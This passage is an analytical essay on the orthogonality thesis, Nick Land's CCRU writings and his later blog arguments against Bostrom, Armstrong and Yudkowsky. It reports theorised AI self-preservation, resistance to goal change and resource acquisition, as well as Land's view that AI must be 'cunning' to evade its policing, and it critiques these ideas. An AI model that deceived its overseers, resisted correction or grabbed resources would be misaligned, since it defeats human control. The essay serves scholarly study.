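# Nick Land, the Neorationalists and Effective Accelerationism on the Orthogonality Thesis and Superintelligence

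## The orthogonality thesis and who disputes it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named it in a 2012 paper on how very capable artificial minds would behave, and it is now a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. If Bostrom is right, making a machine more intelligent will not necessarily make it kinder. A mind far more capable than any human might, for example, care only about counting grains of sand.

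The familiar objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently clever mind would discover the right morality and live by it. Two lines of continental philosophy object on other grounds. Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, holds that intelligence serves only its own growth, and that goals people impose on it will not last. He calls his opponents "orthogonalists", meaning anyone who treats intelligence as a tool for values that come from outside it. Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani, drawing on Hegel and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, hold that general intelligence is a shared practice of giving and revising reasons, so a mind unable to question its purposes would lack part of what makes intelligence general.

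### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that an agent combining "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal" is logically possible. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with another goal. Bostrom's deliberately silly examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on Boracay (a Philippine island), calculating the decimals of pi for ever, and filling the reachable universe with paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example in the debate.

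Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He keeps the first definition narrow on purpose. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his thesis concerns only planning, and the man could still be an excellent planner. He argues similarly about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

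To contradict Bostrom, Brassier and Negarestani would therefore have to show that a system unable to justify and criticise claims is also worse at achieving its goals. They can say that reason proper belongs to what Sellars called the space of reasons, where people do justify and criticise claims, and that the ability to plan is not enough to place a machine there. Bostrom can accept that definition of reason and keep his thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work whose lead editor was the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues more bluntly that once an agent can build Dyson spheres (shells of machinery that capture a star's output), it makes no practical difference whether philosophers agree to call it intelligent.

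Bostrom qualified the thesis. A very dim system may lack the memory for very complicated motives, and a self-modifying mind that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay clever for long. In 2012 he called these constraints "weak", a word he left out when he restated the thesis in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the two wordings, argues that the qualifications defeat the thesis, since vast numbers of goals cannot fit into, or cannot survive in, vast numbers of minds. Taken literally that seems right, and the "more or less" in the thesis has to cover many exceptions. But the qualifications rule out goals that are too complicated for the system or that undermine themselves, and making paperclips is neither. The post ends by allowing that goals could vary far more among possible minds than our experience of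 humans and animals suggests.

### Possible, buildable, likely

Bostrom's sentence is about what could exist. People who cite it often want to support a stronger claim, perhaps that humans could actually build a superintelligence with more or less any goal, or that we should expect strange goals in the ones we do build. Showing that such a superintelligence could exist doesn't establish either claim.

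In a footnote, Bostrom denies that his thesis would make it practically easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who already knew how to construct the intelligent part. He is less guarded elsewhere in the paper, where he writes that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values, a forecast about engineering that needs engineering evidence.

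*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of defending the thesis as a claim about possibility when challenged, then talking as if intelligence and motivation were statistically independent, which would make a friendly machine very unlikely. The name adds to the confusion, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. After the question was reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the poll is weak evidence of how common the confusion is. The logical point doesn't depend on the poll. The possibility claim is compatible with a strong correlation in practice, for instance because nearly all developers want machines that people can live with,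 or because a system cannot model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

Arbital has its own weak and strong forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any given goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and that the only difficulty in building its mind is the difficulty of the goal itself. Arbital's test of the strong form is to imagine aliens who pay us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip. We would work out how to make a great many of them. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do at least as well as we would. It would be false if the agent had to be a bit stupid not to notice how pointless paperclips are.

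Geraschenko (2016), a critic within this circle, argued in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* that the thesis is "true-but-useless" in the form people defend and implausible in the form they rely on. There are a great many integers, he pointed out, yet none has two different prime factorisations. The space of minds could likewise be enormous and still obey theorems that tie great cognitive power to certain goals. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the space was only meant to loosen people's intuitions, not to persuade sceptics, and that the case for the thesis rests on the later arguments, above all the argument that agents preserve their goals.

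### Hume and the paperclip maximiser

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought that we use reason to find out what is true and what leads to what, but that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Action also requires a passion, meaning a desire of some kind. No desire is therefore contrary to reason in itself, and Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He also observed that moralists tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

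Orthogonalists can use Hume's account of motivation to answer the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs (say, that cruelty is wrong), and that those beliefs bring certain motives. Many philosophers reject Hume's account, so Bostrom takes care not to depend on it. He offers three other possible answers, any one of which would be enough. Beliefs might motivate, but a strong enough standing desire could override them. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. Or someone might be able to build a powerful optimiser so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

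Yudkowsky's argument turns Hume's distinction into a design. Take two questions:

- How many paperclips would result from following a given policy?
- Which policy would result in a great many paperclips?

Both are questions of fact. A capable mind could answer them whether or not it cared about paperclips, as we would if the aliens were paying. A system built to compute the answers and act on them would pick the policy π with the highest expected number of paperclips, E[paperclips | π]. The rest of the system would stay the same if "paperclips" were replaced with any other measurable outcome. The system never has to work out what it ought to do. According to Arbital's entry, it therefore has no moral disagreement with a human being it takes apart for raw material, because it is not computing anything about morality.

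A mind that cared only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism, because physics is useful for making paperclips. We can see that it is useful, and a mind at least as clever as ours would see it too. This answers the natural objection that such a mind would be a poor scientist because it would have no curiosity about anything else.

A better objection is that the same argument would show that brilliant minds which believe 2 + 2 = 5 are possible. Arbital concedes this for the cruder arguments, which rely only on the number of possible minds and so don't distinguish false arithmetic from odd preferences. The two cases differ because a mind with false arithmetic will build bridges that fall down, while one with an odd preference can still know everything we know about bridges.

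How far this argument applies depends on whether a real mind, with limited time and memory, can be divided neatly into a part that works out facts and a part that ranks outcomes. The division is easy to write down for a mind with unlimited computing power, but real thinkers have to choose what to think about, and that choice already involves a ranking. Arbital's answer is that the final goal can supply the ranking, because some facts are more useful than others for achieving it. This is plausible, but the formal work behind it was far from practical. As of early 2017, the best models of agents that reason about themselves and keep their goals needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought it quite possible that only some goals remain stable in powerful agents with bounded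 resources, and in the comments under the entry he called Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence way too high. He added that most ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news, because he thought humane goals were more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips.

### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, wrote the longest early argument for the thesis, which he circulated as a draft before it appeared in print in 2013. In *General purpose intelligence*, he first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. He then argues in three stages that move roughly from possible minds to buildable ones.

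Armstrong starts with agents in the abstract. He wrongly wrote that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, would work with any goal. A reader pointed out that AIXI can maximise only a reward signal that arrives through its senses, and Armstrong accepted the correction. That leaves his argument about the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who thinks a goal G cannot go with high intelligence must also think that a human society would be bound to fail to design an efficient agent with goal G, even if it badly wanted one and had a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds that hard to believe of any ordinary goal.

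For machines of roughly human ability, he argues from the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If a person can have a goal, it should be possible to build a machine with that goal and about the same ability. Instrumental goals extend the range much further. People threatened with a gun will do nearly anything, and do it competently, and an engineer could in principle build one system that contains both the gunman and the hostage.

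The thesis is harder to defend for superhuman machines, because the process that produces them might influence their goals. Armstrong distinguishes the modest claim that a few goals are out of reach from the bold claim that all superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals. His first argument against the bold claim is that designers who suspected their machine would drift from the goal they gave it would do everything they could to stop the drift. The bold claim requires them to fail nearly every time. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Anyone could connect it to a modest machine with goal G, which would query the oracle about the results of each possible action and pick the best one for G. Denying the thesis therefore seems to require denying that oracles are possible.

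These are good arguments against the view that convergence is inevitable, but much weaker ones against the view that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that Armstrong spends most of his effort on the first view. Armstrong partly agrees, saying near the end that the thesis is as much about our ignorance as about machines. He expects it to have "pretty much collapsed" on the eve of the first real AIs, because by then people will know which designs are in use and which goals they tend to produce.

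### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a machine with a peculiar goal would not choose a better one just because it could rewrite its own motives, since being able to change them gives it no motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. In the better-known version, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He foresees that he would act on that desire and people would die, and he refuses because he judges this outcome by the values he has now.

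The paperclip maximiser is in the same position. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why in reply to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think that a generally intelligent machine would reflect on its goals and improve them. If the maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its goal at that point is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal.

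Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more basic than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. He lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already has a goal about what sort of agent to be. People who decide to have a child often expect to come to love it for its own sake, although they do not yet. These cases weaken the argument more for humans than for machines, because most of us are unsure what our final goals are. Land later imagined offering Gandhi a different pill, one that makes him think better and may change his values along the way.

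The Gandhi argument also starts from an agent that already has a definite goal and knows what that goal is. It gives a reason why such an agent would keep its goal, but leaves open whether the agents people build will be like this.

### Omohundro drives

Orthogonalists think that intelligent agents with different goals will still tend to have some drives in common. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own workings, improve themselves and, in doing so, make their goals explicit. Bostrom's related doctrine, instrumental convergence, covers self-preservation, goal-content integrity, better thinking, better technology and the acquisition of resources, all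 of which are useful to an agent whether it wants to compute pi or cure malaria.

Orthogonalists argue that even if every advanced mind wants to survive and grow, it wants these things for the sake of other goals, which can still vary. They therefore don't see the shared wants as a concession. Bostrom dislikes calling such wants "drives" because the word suggests an urge. He remarks that filing a tax return is a useful step towards most of what people want out of life, but nobody has a drive to do it.

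The two views differ on cases where more intelligence would not help an agent achieve its goal. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to improve its thinking beyond what its goal requires, and an agent with access to good advice might need little intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. This would be strange if intelligence served only its own growth, but it makes sense under the orthogonality thesis.

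In the case that worries people most, though, the difference could be very hard to see. Bostrom thinks that an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put a very high value on improving its own mind. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32. For a long time, such a machine would look from the outside much like the self-expanding intelligence that Land describes. Bostrom works out most of this argument for a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, and he says that competition between superintelligences complicates the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. An opponent could therefore grant that a paperclip maximiser is possible but doubt that it would last among rivals whose only goal is to grow.

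### The parties

The people in this dispute did not all know one another, and some of them would object to sharing a list.

- From 1995, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group at the University of Warwick around Sadie Plant and Nick Land, wrote about machines and capitalism as one self-propelling process. Much of what people now call accelerationism goes back to it. The term covers a family of views that want the technological and economic processes of capitalism to intensify, for very different ends.
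- From 2006, the rationalist bloggers gathered around the website Overcoming Bias and then, from 2009, LessWrong. Yudkowsky was their most prolific writer on AI. They have no connection with the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.
- From the late 2000s, Brassier, and after him Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale, developed the position that goes by the name of neorationalism or rational inhumanism. Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) is its fullest statement on AI.
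- From 2013, Land attacked orthogonality on his blog *Outside in*, at a site named Xenosystems, and the rationalists were among his targets.
- From 2022, the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, called online for the fastest possible development of AI and technology, and took some of their ideas from Land.

Land and the neorationalists both use "inhuman" with approval, but "inhumanism" has come to name two opposed ideas. In Land's writing, the inhuman is a process (capital or machine intelligence) that uses human beings for a while and then replaces them. For Negarestani and Brassier, it is something that human beings do. Rational beings can discover that their picture of what a human is was wrong, and they must then revise it, however far the revision takes them from where they began.

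## Machines and capital in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land developed his idea of the inhuman at Warwick in the early 1990s, about twenty years before Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Most of it is in three short essays: *Circuitries* (1992), *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994). All three predate the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which its members dated from October 1995, though readers usually treat them as products of the unit.

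### The unit at Warwick

In the mid-1990s, Times Higher Education's *Cyber seers*, a report on Warwick's Virtual Futures conference, suggested calling Land, Plant and their students "cybernetic materialists", and one person there estimated that they included 70 per cent of the philosophy graduate school. Land gave "Meltdown" at the 1994 conference at ten in the morning, when most of the audience was worn out from a rave the night before, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

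Plant, a research fellow, directed the new unit. Its circle included Mark Fisher, later a well-known critic of capitalism; the music writer Kodwo Eshun; and Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9. Brassier did his doctorate at Warwick in the same period. When Plant left academia in 1997, Land became the unit's leading figure, and he resigned his lectureship the following year.

The unit's standing at the university was never clear. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier (2011) say in their introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, the collection of Land's writings, that Warwick disowned the unit immediately. A communiqué of November 1997, which opens *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)*, describes the unit as the name of a door in the philosophy department and reports the official position that it "does not, has not, and will never exist". Reynolds (2009) says in *Renegade Academia*, a magazine feature he wrote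 ten years before posting it online, that by 1999 the members were working from an office on the main street of Leamington Spa, a few miles from the university. The group drifted apart in the early 2000s.

### Intelligence as exploration

Land began as a reader of Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind supplies the basic forms of experience, such as space, time and causation, and that people can experience the world only through these forms. As Mackay and Brassier explain, Land read this as an unintended description of modern Europe, which depends on labour and materials from outside but admits them only as things to buy and sell. He thought Kant's question about where new knowledge comes from had the same structure as the capitalist's question about where continued growth will come from.

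Land contrasted intelligence with knowledge. In his view, knowledge orders what we already have, whereas intelligence explores and may change the explorer. He also thought of intelligence as impersonal, working through people without belonging to them. Bostrom's definition concerns prediction and planning, which an agent can excel at without ever exploring in Land's sense. The two men were therefore using the word partly for different things before either had heard of the other.

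### Runaway feedback

Land took his account of how intelligence grows from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system's output returns as input. Suppose each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by r. If r is between 0 and 1, the disturbance fades, which is called negative feedback. A thermostat does this when it cuts the heating in a warm room. If r is greater than 1, the disturbance grows to rⁿ times its original size after n trips, which is called positive feedback. The usual example is the howl of a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker.

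In *Circuitries*, Land quotes a textbook warning that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system. He replies that this is true only of "short-range runaway circuits", which burn themselves out. He distinguishes these from long-range runaway circuits, which alter their own design as they grow and survive only in the sense that "the self is perpetuated as something redesigned".

Land's circuit already conflicts with the argument about Gandhi's pill, because that argument depends on a goal staying fixed while everything else changes, and nothing in the circuit stays fixed. But Land doesn't show that an intelligent system must be a circuit of this kind, and his examples are weak: Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine's "dissipative structures", which are patterns that persist only while energy flows through them. Only Prigogine's structures come from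 laboratory science, and many of them settle into a steady pattern and stay there.

### Desiring machines

The remaining concepts come from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They thought that desire produces things by making connections, whereas psychoanalysts generally treated it as a longing for something missing and traced it back to the family. A desiring machine is anything that draws on a flow from something else and passes on a flow of its own. A baby's mouth and the breast that feeds it are two connected desiring machines, as are a trader and a screen of prices. In their account, the person who seems to have the desires is one of the things these machines produce.

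Deleuze and Guattari's other main term, deterritorialization, means detaching something from the place or custom that held it. For example, a peasant driven off the land can sell his labour to any factory in the country. Reterritorialization means tying things to a place or custom again. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism constantly does both, breaking up old communities and then propping up the family and the nation to keep the results governable.

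In *Machinic Desire*, Land joined this scheme to the cybernetic one by equating deterritorialization with positive feedback and reterritorialization with negative feedback. This is a problem because Deleuze and Guattari describe two sides of a single process, whereas Land separates them into a driving force and a restraint, which suggests that someone could remove the restraint.

*Anti-Oedipus* asks whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market and "accelerate the process". Land quotes this passage in *Meltdown*, and later accelerationists treat it as a founding text. But in their next large book, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari warned repeatedly that breaking down every structure too fast ends in collapse or in something like Nazism. In his essay *Making It with Death*, Land dismissed these warnings as a loss of nerve that threatened to tame everything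 the two men had achieved.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Land never sets out his argument about capital step by step, but readers can reconstruct it from his essays. Capital is a positive feedback loop, since firms use profits to make further profits, whatever their owners are like. Land asks what could be more impersonal than a capitalist trying to double $10 billion. Greed seems the wrong word for this, because hardly anyone has a use for the second $10 billion, and Land concludes that the desire belongs to the loop rather than to the capitalist.

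Markets also process information that nobody holds in full, and Land calls them the "immanent intelligence" of production. Competition then pushes firms to replace human labour and judgement with machines, so the loop funds ever more computing power. Eventually the machines help design new machines and markets, and the loop becomes long-range. In *Machinic Desire* Land therefore describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". On his account, AI has been assembling itself for centuries and doesn't need a laboratory to build it.

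Land's argument is weak where it infers that capital is intelligent because it amplifies itself. An epidemic also amplifies itself, but it doesn't plan. Markets do more than epidemics, since prices can coordinate people who have never met. But much of the planning in a market is done by firms and individuals, and Land gives no way to tell how much would remain without them. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his concept of capital, similarly argues that contradictions in his philosophy give good reason to doubt the break he celebrates between capital and human subjectivity.

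Land offers a precedent for machines taking over from the humans who built them. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that evolution began with clay crystals, which varied and underwent selection long before there were genes. In his account, the crystals came to form components of DNA, which eventually copied itself without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines might now do to us what DNA did to clay. If Cairns-Smith was right, a helper can take over from the thing that built it, but one conjectural case can't show that helpers generally do so.

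*Meltdown* tells the same story as prophecy. Land lists a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, starting at 256 years, so the dates converge on 2012. Land doesn't say what happened in 1756 or 1884, and he seems to have chosen the dates to fit the arithmetic. His predictions about technology were more accurate. He expected connectionist AI, meaning neural networks, to escape both theory and prediction, unlike AI that follows rules written by programmers. Neural networks did come to dominate the field, and their designers still often fail to predict what they will do.

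### The Human Security System

Land calls the brakes the Human Security System. It covers the state, the family, schools, religion and the individual self, which he regards as a miniature fortress. He opens *Machinic Desire* with the first scene of the film *Blade Runner* and sides with the replicant, a manufactured human, who shoots the examiner testing whether he is one.

In *Meltdown* the system also polices AI. The essay borrows the "Turing cops" from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), where they stop artificial minds from growing too clever. Land expects AI to arrive as somebody's property, with rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics burned into its memory and the police already waiting, so he thinks it "has to be cunning from the start". Bostrom would expect much the same cunning from a machine whose goal was to count sand, so we could not learn which of the two was right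 from seeing a machine deceive its owners.

Land thinks attempts to slow down commerce and computing will fail, partly because states have to encourage both to keep up with one another, even though both weaken the states' control. This is one of the better arguments in the essays, but Land tends to write as if it made restraint impossible, when it only makes restraint look difficult.

### Hyperstition

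The unit's best-known coinage, hyperstition, dates from its later years. A 1999 special issue of its pamphlet series, *Abstract Culture*, was titled *Digital Hyperstition*. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself real. Gibson's "cyberspace" is an example. When *Neuromancer* made the word famous, there was no such place. Engineers, investors and journalists adopted the word and the picture of a space one could enter, and they used both in deciding what to build and what to call it. By the mid-1990s, people spoke of going into cyberspace as if it were a real place.

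Land connects this with his talk of invasion from the future. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on his theory of time, finds in it the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. The cyberspace example can be explained without either claim. A novel published in 1984 influenced the engineers of the 1980s, as did their own expectations, and these causes came before their effects. Hyperstition is a good account of how hype can change what people build, but most fictions don't come true, and it doesn't help predict which ones will.

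It changes the purpose of Land's predictions. "Meltdown" would succeed if it brought the future it describes a little closer, whether or not it convinced anyone.

### Ahead of the orthogonality dispute

These essays already contain two premises of Land's later case against orthogonality. One is that nobody can judge the process from outside it. Wiener had worried that cybernetics could be used for good or evil. Land mocks him as a moralist and answers that "we no longer judge at all, we function". *Meltdown* compares the process to an infection, which a person could evaluate from outside only if he were insulated from it. Nobody is, so "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion". If that is right, there are no designers like those imagined in the orthogonality thesis, who choose a machine's goal from a safe distance.

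But people inside a process can still judge it, even if their position may bias them. A doctor who catches a disease can recognise it as a disease and want to be rid of it. Land also judges by a standard when he makes efficiency the final criterion, and he has chosen that standard over others.

The other premise is that means turn into ends. *Circuitries* distinguishes tools from machines, saying that "where gadgets are used, machines function". A tool serves its user's purpose, but Land thinks that efficient tools escape their users' control. Mackay and Brassier point to two fictional cases. Kurtz, in the film *Apocalypse Now*, becomes so effective at his methods that they stop serving the war he was sent to fight. Wintermute, the AI in *Neuromancer*, manipulates human beings to free itself from the family that owns it. Wintermute is an awkward example for Land because its designer built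 in the compulsion to get free, so it is doing what its designer wanted when it escapes its owners.

Money is a more convincing case, since people first wanted it for what it buys and firms now pursue it to have more of it. An orthogonalist can accept this too, because a system that turns everything it can reach into more capital seems much like a paperclip maximiser with a different product. It would be another example of great capability serving an odd goal. To refute Bostrom, Land would have to show that growth is the only goal such a system could keep, which he doesn't attempt in the 1990s essays.

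In these essays, Land cites Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, but he was writing many years before Bostrom's paper and Yudkowsky's chapter. He does not distinguish between final and instrumental goals or discuss whether an agent would protect its goals. He barely considers a single artificial agent, since the intelligence he describes is spread across a planet. He took up those questions only later, on his blog.

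### Plant and Fisher

Others in the unit used the same material for different purposes. *Cyberpositive* (1994), which Plant wrote with Land, links markets, drugs, viruses and the breakdown of state control through positive feedback. Plant shared Land's distrust of mastery. In the interview in Reynolds's *Sadie Plant and "Writing on Drugs"*, she called it "a big Western error" to think that individuals or even groups can control things. But her main book of those years, *Zeros + Ones* (1997), is a feminist history of computing. It groups women with machines because men had treated both as instruments and were losing control of both. For Plant, then, some human beings stood to gain from the loss of control, whereas Land wrote in "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

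In "Terminator vs Avatar", a 2012 talk printed in Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#*, Fisher used Land's essays to challenge the left. He valued Land as an opponent who made it hard for socialists to stay nostalgic for the world before capitalism. But he thought Land had lost Deleuze and Guattari's most important point, that capitalism cannot throw off its human face because it needs the family, the nation and other old forms to hold it together. He also denied that capitalism is simply the market, since giant firms spend much of their effort avoiding competition.

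People can see capital as a runaway process without welcoming it. Mackay and Avanessian describe how the French Marxist Jacques Camatte argued in the 1970s that capital had become independent of human will. Camatte concluded that people should leave the world capital had made.

### Argument and style

Many academic readers have complained that Land asserts things without arguing for them. "Neo-China arrives from the future", for example, is a complete paragraph of "Meltdown", and the surrounding text gives no reasons for it. Mackay and Brassier, his editors, defend the style as a consequence of the theory. If nobody can describe the process from outside, then Land would be pretending to occupy a position he says is impossible by writing a detached academic essay. He tried instead to write texts that took part in what they described, combining philosophy with science fiction and dance music,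 and for him writing became "nothing but a machine for intensification". Mackay and Brassier add that he could do conventional academic work extremely well, and his early essays on Kant support this.

The defence makes the style consistent with the theory, but it gives no reason to believe the theory to someone who doubts its claim that there is no outside. Mackay and Brassier see problems in the content as well. By the late 1990s Land was writing that repression extends down to cells and rocks, and they ask how he could then justify his claim that capitalism, alone on earth, has the power to undo it. Brassier later took his own criticism of Land much further. Still, the two editors warn readers not to use the gaps in Land's positive theory as an excuse for ignoring his attack on the idea that human beings steer history.

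## Nick Land's arguments against orthogonality

Land returned to artificial intelligence as a blogger in China. According to Spike Art Magazine, he moved to Shanghai, turned sharply to the right and reappeared in the 2010s among the neoreactionaries, a loose group of anti-democratic bloggers. Urbanomic's *Nick Land*, a short profile by one of his publishers, calls him a writer, journalist and blogger. In 2013 he started *Outside in*, the blog where he made most of his case against orthogonality. It later became inactive and disappeared from the web, but many of the posts survive in archived copies and in two printed selections, *Xenosystems Fragments* (2023) and *Xenosystems*.

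Land's blog posts are shorter and plainer than his Warwick essays. *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), by a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Land's admirers now tell newcomers to start with the blog. Land wrote his posts on orthogonality before Arbital had an entry on the subject, so he is arguing against Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's earlier pieces.

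### Neoreaction

Neoreaction began with Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin argued that universities and the press, which he called the Cathedral, hold the real power in a democracy, and that a state would do better if it were run like a company, by a chief executive. Land gave the movement its other name with his essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). In it he writes that, for hard-core neoreactionaries, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself", because it feeds private vices and resentments until they become society-wide crimes. They put little faith in having a say in government ("voice") and want the freedom to leave for a state that governs better ("exit").

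Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* describes the Dark Enlightenment as a movement of online right-wingers sceptical of liberal democracy. According to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, Land set out to debunk the idea behind human rights, that we are all part of one humanity.

Land divided neoreactionaries into religious traditionalists, ethnic nationalists and techno-commercialists, and he belonged to the last group. He rejected white nationalism as revolutionary populism. He spoke more favorably of "human biodiversity", the movement's name for the study of inherited differences between human populations, which its followers believe include differences in intelligence.

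In "Hell-Baked", Land says that neoreaction is social Darwinist, and he accepts the label for himself. He defines social Darwinism as "the proposition that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". He thinks we are entirely products of natural selection and cannot judge it from outside. He argues that everything complex that we value, including intelligence, exists because selection killed off far larger numbers of organisms that lacked it, so "everything of value has been built in Hell". He adds that whatever escapes selection degenerates, whether genes, individuals, societies or cultures.

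Land's claim about the past is mostly ordinary biology in lurid language, but his claim about degeneration goes much further. Harmful mutations can build up when selection relaxes, but Land gives no comparable mechanism for cultures, and people often do their best thinking when they are not struggling to survive.

These politics affect his argument about AI mainly through his distrust of discussion as a way of settling anything. People who exit don't have to persuade those they leave, and it becomes clear over time which arrangement lasts. Land sees science the same way, since a failed experiment can refute a theory whether or not its supporters agree. So when he considers what a superintelligence would value, he tends to ask which values would win.

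### Intelligence as local order

In "What Is Intelligence?" Land treats IQ as a proxy for intelligence, measured by tests in simulated conditions. He says intelligence itself produces "local extropy", a reduction of entropy in one place. The word "extropy" comes from the Extropians, a group of futurists who influenced the young Yudkowsky.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can see of a system. In the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula it is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Gas spread through a room has a far higher W than the same gas squeezed into a corner, so we expect it to spread. The entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, but part of it can become more ordered if the rest becomes more disordered:

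ΔS(here) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

A refrigerator works like this. It cools its contents and heats the kitchen by more than enough to compensate.

A version of the idea applies to choices and plans. If undirected processes would produce some result only once in 1,024 tries, a system that produces it reliably has contributed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of improbability. Yudkowsky measures an optimiser's power in a similar way, but he counts how rarely chance would produce a result at least as good by the optimiser's own preferences. His measure can't be calculated without specifying a goal. Land's definition includes no goal, which fits his rejection of the idea that intelligence takes its purposes from elsewhere.

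Order alone can't be enough for intelligence, because water also loses entropy when it freezes into a snowflake. Land adds that intelligence needs a "cybernetic infrastructure", meaning feedback that corrects behaviour in the light of results. A refrigerator with a thermostat has some of that too, so a third requirement, that the order should keep itself going, does most to distinguish intelligence. Land speaks of bubbles of "self-sustaining improbability". An animal that finds its own food fits this description much better than a refrigerator.

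Land's definition of intelligence doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser, though. A planet covered in paperclips is a highly improbable state, and a machine that made and maintained them would have to be extremely good at correcting its mistakes, so it would count as very intelligent. Land needs separate arguments to show that no such machine could exist, or that none would last.

### Omohundro drives as the only purposes

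Land's simplest argument is in "Against Orthogonality". He takes orthogonalists to claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He points out that even orthogonalists accept that some values come with advanced intelligence, namely the Omohundro drives, which he lists as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. Orthogonalists call these drives instrumental. Land replies that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

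We can set out the argument like this:

1. Every purpose that really exists came about through natural processes.
2. Nature has only ever made a final goal by enlarging an instrumental one.
3. The instrumental goals of advanced minds in general are the Omohundro drives.
4. Therefore the only real purposes are Omohundro drives, perhaps in an overgrown form.

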